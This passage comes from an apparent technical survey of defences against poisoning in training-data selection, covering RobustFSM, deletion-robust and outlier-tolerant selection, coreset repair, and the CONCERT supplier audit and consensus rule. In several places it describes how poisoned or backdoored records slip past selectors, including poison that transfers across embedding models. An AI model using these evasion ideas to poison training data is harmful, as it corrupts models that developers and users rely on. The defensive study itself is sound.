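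The server needs both groups because it doesn't know which attack it faces. Under Random, the dishonest votes differ from each other, so the similar group tends to leave them out. Under Include, they are nearly identical, so the varied group tends to leave them out. A version with only the similar group did worse than FedCG under Include, and one with only the varied group did worse than FedCG under Random.

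Many federated systems replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes. An attacker with fewer than half of the votes can't move this median arbitrarily far from the honest ones. But Tran and colleagues found that the median did much worse than the ordinary average under Include. Each vote is a list of zeros and ones, so no vote is very far from any other and the guarantee gives little protection. For example, if 34 honest clients voted for completely different records and 26 dishonest clients all voted for the same ones, the geometric median would be exactly the dishonest vote.

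### Results by dataset and attack

The researchers simulated 60 clients choosing from 500 images. The clients chose 10 images from CIFAR-10 or 9 from PATHMNIST, a collection of medical images of nine tissue types. Each client's function was facility location over its own images.

The table shows the quality of the final subset for the honest clients. A score of 100% means it was as good as FedCG's subset without an attack, and 0% means it was no better than a random subset. The paper's text gives figures for RobustFSM only for the case where 33% of clients lie.

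| Data and attack | Dishonest clients | FedCG | RobustFSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Random | 49% | above 90% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Include | 33% | 80% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, Include | 49% | below 70% | – |
| PATHMNIST, Reverse | 33% | about 60% | close to 100% |
| PATHMNIST, Include | 25% | below 50% | – |
| PATHMNIST, Include | 33% | 40% | 85% |
| PATHMNIST, Include | 49% | 0% | – |

Under the 33% Include attack on PATHMNIST, RobustFSM chose five of the nine images that FedCG picks without an attack, while FedCG chose only one.

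Tran and colleagues report an improvement of up to 200%, but the largest gain in the table is from 40% to 85%, or about 113%, so they probably mean that quality roughly doubled. The scale also magnifies differences, because 0% stands for a random subset rather than no coverage. If a random subset already had 90% of the best coverage, a score of 40% would mean 94% of the best coverage.

The case where 33% of clients are dishonest also suits RobustFSM unusually well. RobustFSM keeps 40 of the 60 votes, and exactly 40 clients are honest, so a perfect choice would exclude every dishonest vote. At 49%, only 31 clients are honest, so any 40 votes include at least 9 dishonest ones. The researchers report similar results at 25% and 49%, but the defence should work less well at 49%.

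RobustFSM is a heuristic, and the paper proves no limit on the damage an attacker can do. An attacker might evade it with votes that are neither very similar nor very different, so that neither group excludes them.

The experiments don't test whether RobustFSM excludes poison, because the dishonest clients only cast false votes and the candidate images are ordinary. If a poisoned image represented the honest clients' data well, those clients would vote for it.

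### Keeping a subset useful after deletions

Deletion-robust submodular maximization does come with a proof. Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause (2017), in *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization*, developed it for services whose users can withdraw their data. Records arrive one at a time, and users may later withdraw up to m of them. Let V be the records received so far and D those withdrawn. The algorithm can store only some of the records, but it must always be able to produce a subset S of at most k remaining records such that

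f(S) ≥ α · max { f(A) : A ⊆ V ∖ D, |A| ≤ k }.

Here α is the share of the optimum that an ordinary one-pass algorithm guarantees when nothing is deleted. For Sieve-Streaming, α is nearly one half.

A larger budget alone doesn't protect the subset from the withdrawal of records. Suppose the first record covers every subject and each later record covers only one. An algorithm that keeps only records that add coverage will keep the first and reject all the others, however large its budget. If the first record's owner withdraws it, the subset will be empty.

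A planted record can cause much the same problem. In the worked example, the central record kept every clean A record out of a subset of 398. If the developer found and deleted that central record, the similarity between each A record and its nearest chosen record would fall from 0.97 to 0.2.

The solution runs m + 1 copies of the one-pass algorithm in a chain. The first copy passes every record it rejects to the second, the second passes its rejects to the third, and so on, so no two copies store the same record. When a user deletes a stored record, the algorithm shuts down the copy that held it and sends that copy's other records down the chain. Up to m deletions can shut down at most m copies, so at least one keeps running. The first copy still running has processed every remaining record, so its usual guarantee still applies.

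For large training sets, this protection can require more memory than keeping all the data. With a selection budget of 10,000 and up to 1,000 deletions, 1,001 full copies could hold about 10 million records. If the pool had only 100,000 records, the developer could store them all and run the selection again. *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization at Scale* (2017) reduces the memory for a selection budget of k and d deletions to roughly k + (d log k)/δ² records, while still guaranteeing 1/2 − δ of the optimum on average.

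Random deletions need fewer copies if the subset is small. When each record has a probability p of deletion, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of copies is at least

(1/(1 − p))ᵏ log(1/δ).

With p = 1%, k = 20 and δ = 1%, six copies are enough. But the number of copies needed grows exponentially with k, so this result doesn't help a developer who wants 10,000 records.

In practice, a few copies may work better than the theory guarantees. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues used five copies to select 10,000 of about 45.8 million news-click records, then deleted 99% of the data at random. A classifier trained on what remained of the selection did almost as well as one trained on the full data.

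This method could help a developer who identifies poisoned records after selection, because deleting them would no longer leave large gaps in coverage. However, the algorithm doesn't detect poisoned records, and the replacements come from the same pool. If the developer has already trained a model on the poisoned records, deleting them from the subset does not change that model.

### Ignoring a set number of distant points

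Charikar, Khuller and colleagues (2001), in *Algorithms for facility location problems with outliers*, addressed the sensitivity of k-center and related objectives to a few remote points. In their version of k-center, the algorithm may leave up to z points uncovered. It looks for k centres S and a set Z of ignored points that minimise

max { min { d(i, j) : j ∈ S } : i ∉ Z }, with |S| = k and |Z| ≤ z.

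*An Efficient Implementation of the Robust k-Center Clustering Problem* (Schwartz, 2010) describes an algorithm that guesses a radius R and finds the point with the most uncovered points within R. It makes that point a centre, marks everything within 3R of it as covered, and repeats until it has k centres. If at most z points are still uncovered, the guess works. A binary search over the pairwise distances finds a small enough R, and the final radius is at most three times the best possible.

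A short proof by Matt McCutchen shows where the factor of 3 comes from. If one of the k clusters of radius R in the best solution shares a newly covered point with a chosen disc, that point is within R of the chosen centre, and every other point in the cluster is within 2R of that point. The disc of radius 3R around the chosen centre therefore covers the whole cluster. If the algorithm misses part of a cluster, it could have chosen that cluster's centre at any step, so every disc it did choose must have covered at least as many new points as a disc centred there would have. Together, the chosen discs therefore cover at least as many points as the best solution.

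In the worked example on a line, the algorithm can ignore all three planted records if z is 3. With a budget of 2, it chooses one A record and one B record, and the radius is zero. With a budget of 4, however, the basic algorithm goes on to choose two of the planted records, because every clean record is already covered. The developer could prevent this by stopping once three or fewer records are uncovered, but the subset would then have two records instead of four.

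The attacker can also plant more than z records. With planted records at 30, 50, 70 and 90 and a budget of 2, the algorithm can ignore only three of the four. The best solution has a radius of 10 and uses one of its two places for a planted record.

Another version of the greedy algorithm, by Ding and colleagues, has a better guarantee but can also select outliers. At each step, it finds the (1 + ε)z points farthest from the chosen centres and picks one of them at random. If the algorithm may ignore (1 + ε)z points instead of z, a successful run has a radius of at most twice the best possible. However, the guaranteed chance of success per run is only (1 − γ)(ε/(1 + ε))ᵏ⁻¹, where γ is a small allowance for failure at the first step. With ε = 1 and k = 10, this guaranteed chance is at most 1 in 512, so the developer would need to run the algorithm many times.

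This algorithm can still select a point that it is allowed to leave uncovered. If it starts from an A record in the original example, with z = 3 and ε = 1, the six farthest records are the three planted ones and three from group B, so the next pick is poisoned half the time. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) notes that its own algorithm may also choose centres that are outliers in the best solution.

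### Repairing a coreset after someone has altered it

Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam (2026), in *Fault Tolerant Coresets*, study damage after selection, such as a storage fault or deliberate tampering. They focus on k-means, where the objective for a set of k centres is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. An ε-coreset is a weighted subset whose objective value is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the full dataset's for every set of k centres.

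The attacker can change the position and weight of up to f entries in a finished coreset. The developer must then recover an accurate coreset without access to the original data. Storing 2f + 1 labelled copies of each entry and taking a majority vote would work but multiply the storage by 2f + 1. Prabhu and colleagues prove that adding on the order of fk/ε entries is enough. They also prove that some datasets need about this many if the repair method can only discard entries, not reweight the rest.

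The method samples each point with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, the largest share of the total cost that the point can account for under any choice of centres. It gives each sampled point a weight inversely proportional to that probability. If T is the sum of all the sensitivities and the coreset has m entries, no unaltered entry can contribute more than T/m of the full dataset's cost. An altered entry can therefore do little damage unless its influence is well above this limit, which would make it detectable.

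To repair the coreset, the developer removes the entry with the highest sensitivity, recalculates the sensitivities of the rest, and repeats this f times. Removing the top f entries at once can fail because one altered entry can hide another. Suppose all the original entries are at 0, and an attacker moves one to 1 and another very far away. The distant entry keeps the sensitivity of the entry at 1 low, but once the developer removes the distant entry, the one at 1 accounts for the entire cost when the centre is at 0.

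In a test on the ages in a census dataset, an attacker changed 5 of 1,000 entries. The average distortion factor of the cost was 46.9 before the repair and 1.07 after it, where 1 means no distortion.

The repair is designed to recover the original dataset's costs, so it offers no protection if that dataset was already poisoned. Sensitivity sampling can make poison more common among the selected records than in the pool. Suppose k-means uses four centres in the example on a line. The sensitivities of the A records add up to 1, as do those of the B records, and each of the three planted records has a sensitivity of 1. Each draw therefore has a 60% chance of picking a planted record, although these records make up 0.3% of the pool.

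The weights correct for this, so the planted records would have only about 0.3% of the total weight on average. A developer who ignored the weights would train on a set that was about 60% poison. The repair would not single these records out either, because the method would sample each one many times and give every copy a small weight.

### What the objective cannot detect

If a clean record and a poisoned one have the same similarities to every other record, swapping one for the other leaves the facility location score unchanged, because the score depends only on similarities. Even an algorithm that always found the best possible subset would therefore not favor the clean record.

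The score can even favour poisoned records, as it does with the central record in the worked example. The max-min defence in *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Lian, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on altered similarity scores, has the same limitation because it also protects the subset's value.

### What a bound on the poison would add

If a developer knows that the pool contains at most t poisoned records, the usual greedy guarantee leads to a useful result about clean data. Let F_C(S) be the facility location score counting only the clean records as customers, with all similarities between 0 and 1. If S is the greedy subset and S* is the best subset of k clean records, then

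F_C(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F_C(S*) − t.

The greedy guarantee applies to the score over the whole pool, and S* scores at least as high on the whole pool as on the clean records alone. The poisoned customers contribute at most t to the greedy subset's score, so subtracting t gives the bound. With three poisoned records among 1,000, the loss is tiny. The bound guarantees only that the subset covers the clean data well, and some of the records providing that coverage may be poisoned.

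A developer who knows t can also exclude isolated poisoned records by selecting only records that have at least t other records within some distance R. Every selected record is then either clean or within R of a clean one. As in the worked example, this rule can also exclude clean records on rare subjects, and it doesn't exclude a poisoned record that closely resembles clean ones.

A small enough t could be reassuring even if every poisoned record survived selection. Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor that failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a developer who knew that t was below 100 would have some evidence of safety against that backdoor, though not against every attack.

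### What a trusted reference set would add

A developer with some records known to be clean could score a subset only by how well it covers those records. Planted records would then no longer affect what the subset needs to cover. An isolated planted record would add nothing to the score, so the algorithm would never select it before a record that improved coverage.

A central planted record could still be selected first. Suppose the reference set contains ten A records and ten B records from the worked example. The central record's gain at the first step is 10 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.2 = 11.7. The best clean A record, which is in the reference set, has a gain of 1 + 9 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.2 = 11.55.

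Choosing only from the reference set would exclude all poison, but the developer would lose the rest of the pool. To select safely from the wider pool, the developer would need a test that separates harmful records from clean ones, such as a score that is above some threshold for every harmful record and below it for at least some clean ones. Quality ratings don't meet this condition, because the poison that Li and colleagues rewrote also scored highly.

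## Auditing suppliers and requiring two selectors to agree

A developer who can't tell harmful records from clean ones may still notice that too many of one supplier's records are selected, or that two selectors disagree sharply about a record. Ren and colleagues built CONCERT, their defence against the attack on fine-tuning data described earlier, on these two signals. An audit compares how often each supplier's records are selected with what would be expected by chance, and a consensus rule then chooses a new training set of the same size. Neither step requires labelled poison or a detector for harmful content, but the audit requires reliable information about who supplied each record.

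### Comparing a supplier with chance

Suppose a supplier contributes n of the N records in the pool, and the selector keeps k. If the supplier's records were no better or worse than anyone else's, the number selected, X, would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing k records at random without replacement:

Pr[X = x] = C(n, x) · C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The audit's p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed count and all higher counts.

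For example, five suppliers might each contribute four records to a pool of 20, from which the selector keeps five. On average, one record from each supplier would be selected. Of the 15,504 possible selections, 480 contain exactly three of a given supplier's records and 16 contain all four. A supplier with three records selected therefore has a p-value of 496/15,504, or 3.2%, and a supplier with four has a p-value of 0.1%.

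A p-value of 3.2% would look suspicious if the developer tested only one supplier, but with five suppliers it is fairly likely to occur by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of suppliers, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The first threshold here is 1%, so the audit flags a supplier with four places but not one with three. If the individual p-values are valid, the correction keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, even though suppliers compete for the same places.

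The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it aims to limit the average share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. With M suppliers, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 5%/M, and flags the i suppliers with the smallest p-values. If the five p-values were 0.4%, 1.8%, 2.8%, 40% and 90%, Holm's method would flag one supplier and Benjamini–Hochberg would flag three.

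Ren and colleagues checked the audit by randomly reassigning records to equal-sized suppliers 1,000 times, without changing the pool or the selection. With Holm's correction, the audit flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of these simulations. This supports the audit's statistics, but it doesn't show how often the audit would flag honest suppliers, because their records are not random draws from the pool.

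### Why the audit can flag honest suppliers

An honest supplier who writes better answers will also have more records selected than expected by chance. Suppose this supplier provides 1,000 of 10,000 records and the selector keeps 1,500. If the selector keeps 200 of the supplier's records, compared with the 150 expected by chance, the p-value is below 1 in 100,000.

Subject matter can have the same effect. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a submodular selector for language-model training, reports that maths problems were the most frequently selected type in a pool of over 90,000 records. If maths problems made up a larger share of the selection than of the pool, an honest supplier of them could look suspicious.

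Another problem is that a supplier's records often resemble each other. Geneticists use the same test to check whether a group of related genes appears unusually often in a list of significant ones. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* notes that this use depends critically on the genes being independent, and *A method for computing the overall statistical significance of a treatment effect* finds that positive correlation makes results look more significant than they are. In the example with 20 records, if one supplier's four records are near-copies that always rank next to each other, the chance that all four reach the top five is 2/17, or about 12%, instead of 0.1%.

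Ren and colleagues accordingly treat flagged suppliers as candidates for a review that takes quality into account, and not as proven attackers.

### Splitting the poison among suppliers

The audit is much weaker when an attacker uses several accounts. With the poison split among six suppliers, the detection rate fell to 48% for false facts and 34% for insecure code under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and to 28.5% and 17% under Holm's.

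These rates suggest that the suppliers in the test also provided clean records. DEITA selected all 93 insecure-code records, so a supplier that provided 15 of them and nothing else would have a p-value below one in a trillion. If that supplier also provided 135 clean records, selected at the usual 9.3%, about 28 of its 150 records would be selected. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 11% of the time.

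Very small suppliers can also escape detection. With 1,000 suppliers, Holm's first threshold is 0.005%. A supplier with five records, all selected under a 15% budget, has a p-value of about 0.0076%, which is too high to flag.

### Scoring each record by its worse rank

The consensus rule doesn't depend on who supplied a record. It starts with the selector the developer already uses, called the anchor, and adds a partner, the available selector whose rankings correlate least with the anchor's. It converts both sets of scores to ranks between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), so the two scales don't have to match. Each record i then gets the worse of its two ranks,

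g(i) = max { rₐ(i), rₚ(i) },

where rₐ is the anchor's rank and rₚ is the partner's. The rule keeps the k records with the lowest g.

The table shows an invented pool of five records, using whole-number ranks. The attacker has shaped record A to please the anchor.

| Record | Anchor's rank | Partner's rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
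| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With a budget of 2, the anchor alone would choose A and B, while the consensus rule chooses B and C.

Ren and colleagues prove an intersection certificate for this rule. If t is the highest g among the selected records, every selected record is in the top t of both rankings. In the example, t is 3, and both B and C are in each selector's top three. A record that either selector ranks below t can't be selected, however the attacker produced it. But the certificate doesn't limit how many poisoned records both selectors rank highly, and the rule would still choose C if it were poisoned.

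The certificate also becomes weaker as the selectors disagree more. With a 15% budget and identical rankings, every selected record is in the top 15% of both. If the rankings are unrelated, the share of the pool in the top t of both is t², so t has to be √0.15, or about 39%, to fill the budget. If the rankings are exact opposites, t has to be 57.5%. A second selector that disagrees more with the first can exclude more poison, but the developer then has to accept more mediocre records.

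Averaging the two ranks instead would let an excellent rank make up for a poor one. In the insecure-code test, averaging admitted 7 of the 93 poisoned records, while the worse-rank rule admitted none.

### What CONCERT achieved

Both tests used DEITA as the anchor, and the developer fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Retention is the share of the anchor's high-value clean records that remained after reselection.

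| | Insecure code | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | IFD | AlpaGasus |
| Enrichment factor, anchor alone | 6.67 | 3.59 |
| Enrichment factor, partner alone | 0 | 0.17 |
| Enrichment factor, CONCERT | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reduction in harm | 100% | 75% |
| Retention, partner alone | 60.1% | 51.4% |
| Retention, CONCERT | 89.5% | 96.2% |
| Training runs with the defence | 3 | 1 |

The defended models wrote no insecure code in 90 tests on any of three seeds, and their programming scores barely changed. These models, too, had trained on the earlier version of the pool. The 75% reduction for false facts is less certain because it comes from one seed, with one run each for clean, attacked and defended training. The selection figures for insecure code also come from one seed.

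At an enrichment factor of 0.67, a pool of 5,500 records with 500 poisoned still yields about 50 poisoned records among the 825 selected. That might do little harm if the poison consists of false facts, but Muhamed and colleagues planted backdoors with only nine poisoned records among about 900.

Both partner selectors were already safe against the harm in question, and AlpaGasus alone would have admitted less poison than CONCERT did. But CONCERT kept far more of the anchor's clean choices than switching selectors would have. This high retention also suggests that the selectors often agreed about clean records, since the consensus rule would keep only about 39% of the anchor's top choices if the rankings were unrelated.

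The method for choosing a partner has had little testing. IFD was the only candidate for insecure code, so only the false-facts test involved a choice, which was among three selectors. One of them was IFD, which concentrated false facts 3.63-fold when used alone. Ren and colleagues report that an arbitrary partner doesn't make the selection safe, and a low correlation over the whole pool can't guarantee that a partner will reject a particular kind of poison.

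Scoring 5,500 records on an H100 processor took 0.07 hours with DEITA and 0.97 hours with AlpaGasus. The total of 1.04 hours is short compared with fine-tuning, but it excludes the other candidate partners, each of which would need its own scoring pass. At AlpaGasus's rate, scoring a billion web documents would take about 176,000 hours, even if each were as short as a fine-tuning record.

### An attacker who knows the rule

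Ren and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both selectors and the consensus rule. The attacker prepared up to 32 versions of each record and submitted the one with the best g. The rule still selected no insecure code. For false facts, in a pool with weaker poison, the enrichment factor rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the anchor alone.

This attacker could only choose among versions that a fixed generator had already written. If none of them scored well with both selectors, choosing more carefully would not help. An attacker who rewrote the records in response to both scores might do considerably better. The test also used one set of generated records and involved no training.

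Experiments by Li and colleagues give some reason to expect that poisoned records could pass two selectors. Their rewriting method already balances harm against a quality rating, so an attacker could add a second selector's score as another goal, though nobody appears to have tried this against CONCERT. The poison also transferred to QuRater and DEITA, which suggests that two selectors with similar criteria might approve the same records.

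### Auditing a diversity selector

A limited search found no test of CONCERT with a diversity selector. The audit would need no changes, because it uses only the list of selected records. In the earlier k-center example, the selector chose all three planted records with a budget of 4 from a pool of 1,000. If all three came from one supplier, the p-value would be about 1 in 42 million. But an honest supplier of the pool's only three pages in a rare language could get the same p-value.

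The audit would miss a central record. If a supplier contributes one record and the selector chooses it, the p-value equals the budget fraction, such as 15%, even if that record crowds out 600 others. A supplier who submits 100 near-copies and gets one selected would appear to be selected less often than chance would predict. Comparing suppliers only with others who cover similar subjects, an untested proposal, might reduce false flags for rare material but would leave few suppliers in each comparison.

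### Two embedding models

The consensus rule is harder to adapt to diversity selection, because a record's rank depends on which other records the selector has chosen. A developer could run the selector with two embedding models and use the order of selection as the rank. But the two runs might select different, equally good representatives of the same group, and the rule would then reject both.

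Some evidence suggests this would happen often. In *Align, Then Adapt* (2025), a paper on reconstructing images from brain scans, k-center greedy chose 250 images using each of two representations, and the two selections shared only 77 images. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) compared pairs of text embedding models on AI-written assessment items. The models broadly agreed about which items were similar, with average agreement scores of 0.73 to 0.87. Yet of the items kept with either model, only 41% to 57% were kept with both under one screening method, and 67% to 76% under another. Neither paper involved poisoned data.

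A diversity selector could agree even less with a quality or difficulty score. When each selector kept about 10% of the pool, 2% of the records chosen by either *SPICE* or IFD were chosen by both, compared with 5% for *SPICE* and random choice. Requiring such selectors to agree would mean choosing many records that neither ranks near the top.

A developer could instead accept a record only if it adds substantial coverage under both embedding models. This rule hasn't been tested, but it might block a record whose embedding is unusual under one model and ordinary under the other. It wouldn't stop a record whose embeddings are unusual under both.

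Research on search systems suggests that poison can work against several embedding models at once. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages prepared for one model reached the top ten results with five other models an average of 64.7% of the time. *Confundo* (2026) found that preparing poison against three models together also made it more effective against other models. Search systems rank passages by closeness to a query, so these results are better evidence about central records than about isolated ones.

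*TRIS* (2026) describes a defence for search systems that re-embeds retrieved documents with a second model and drops any outside the majority cluster. Its threat model excludes training-data poisoning. A diversity selector could hardly use this majority rule without discarding the rare records it is meant to find.

### Varying the seed or budget

Repeating k-center greedy from different starting records and keeping the records it chooses most often could make the poisoning worse. In the worked example, the selector picks the planted records from any starting point and only the clean record changes, so a vote across runs would favour the planted records.

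Random sampling before selection looks more promising. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) analyses defences that train models on many random subsets and combine their predictions by voting. If five of 50,000 records are poisoned, a random subset of 1,000 contains none of them about 90% of the time. Running a diversity selector inside each random subset would preserve this advantage, but running it on the whole pool first could put the same poison into every subset. This combination is also untested, and training many large language models would usually cost too much.

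Variation helps only if it disrupts what the attack depends on. In the main tests by Lian and colleagues, a shared change to the similarities did much damage only when the pools had the same structure. Repeated runs on the same pool and embeddings also have the same structure, so they may fail together.

Running an ordinary greedy selector with two different budgets and keeping only the records selected both times adds almost no protection, because the result is the same as using the smaller budget alone. In *Confundo*, poison also stayed effective when the number of retrieved documents changed, although the attacker didn't know that number.

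### Logging each pick's marginal gain

A selection log would take little extra work to produce because the greedy algorithm already calculates the gain of each candidate it considers, as described in *apricot* (2019), which documents a software library for submodular selection. CONCERT also records hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its inputs and its selection, so a reviewer can later check which data produced a given training set.

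For facility location, the log could include how much of each gain comes from the record's similarity to itself. In the worked example, self-similarity accounts for the entire gain of an isolated planted record, but only 1 of the central record's 662.4. The developer could use the log to find both isolated records and records that represent an unusually large group. Auditing suppliers by their share of the total gain, as well as by their number of selected records, would make it easier to notice a supplier with one high-gain central record.

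Using logs this way is untested, and legitimate rare or representative records would produce similar entries. If a reviewer found a poisoned record, the developer could rerun the selection without it to see which clean records it had displaced.
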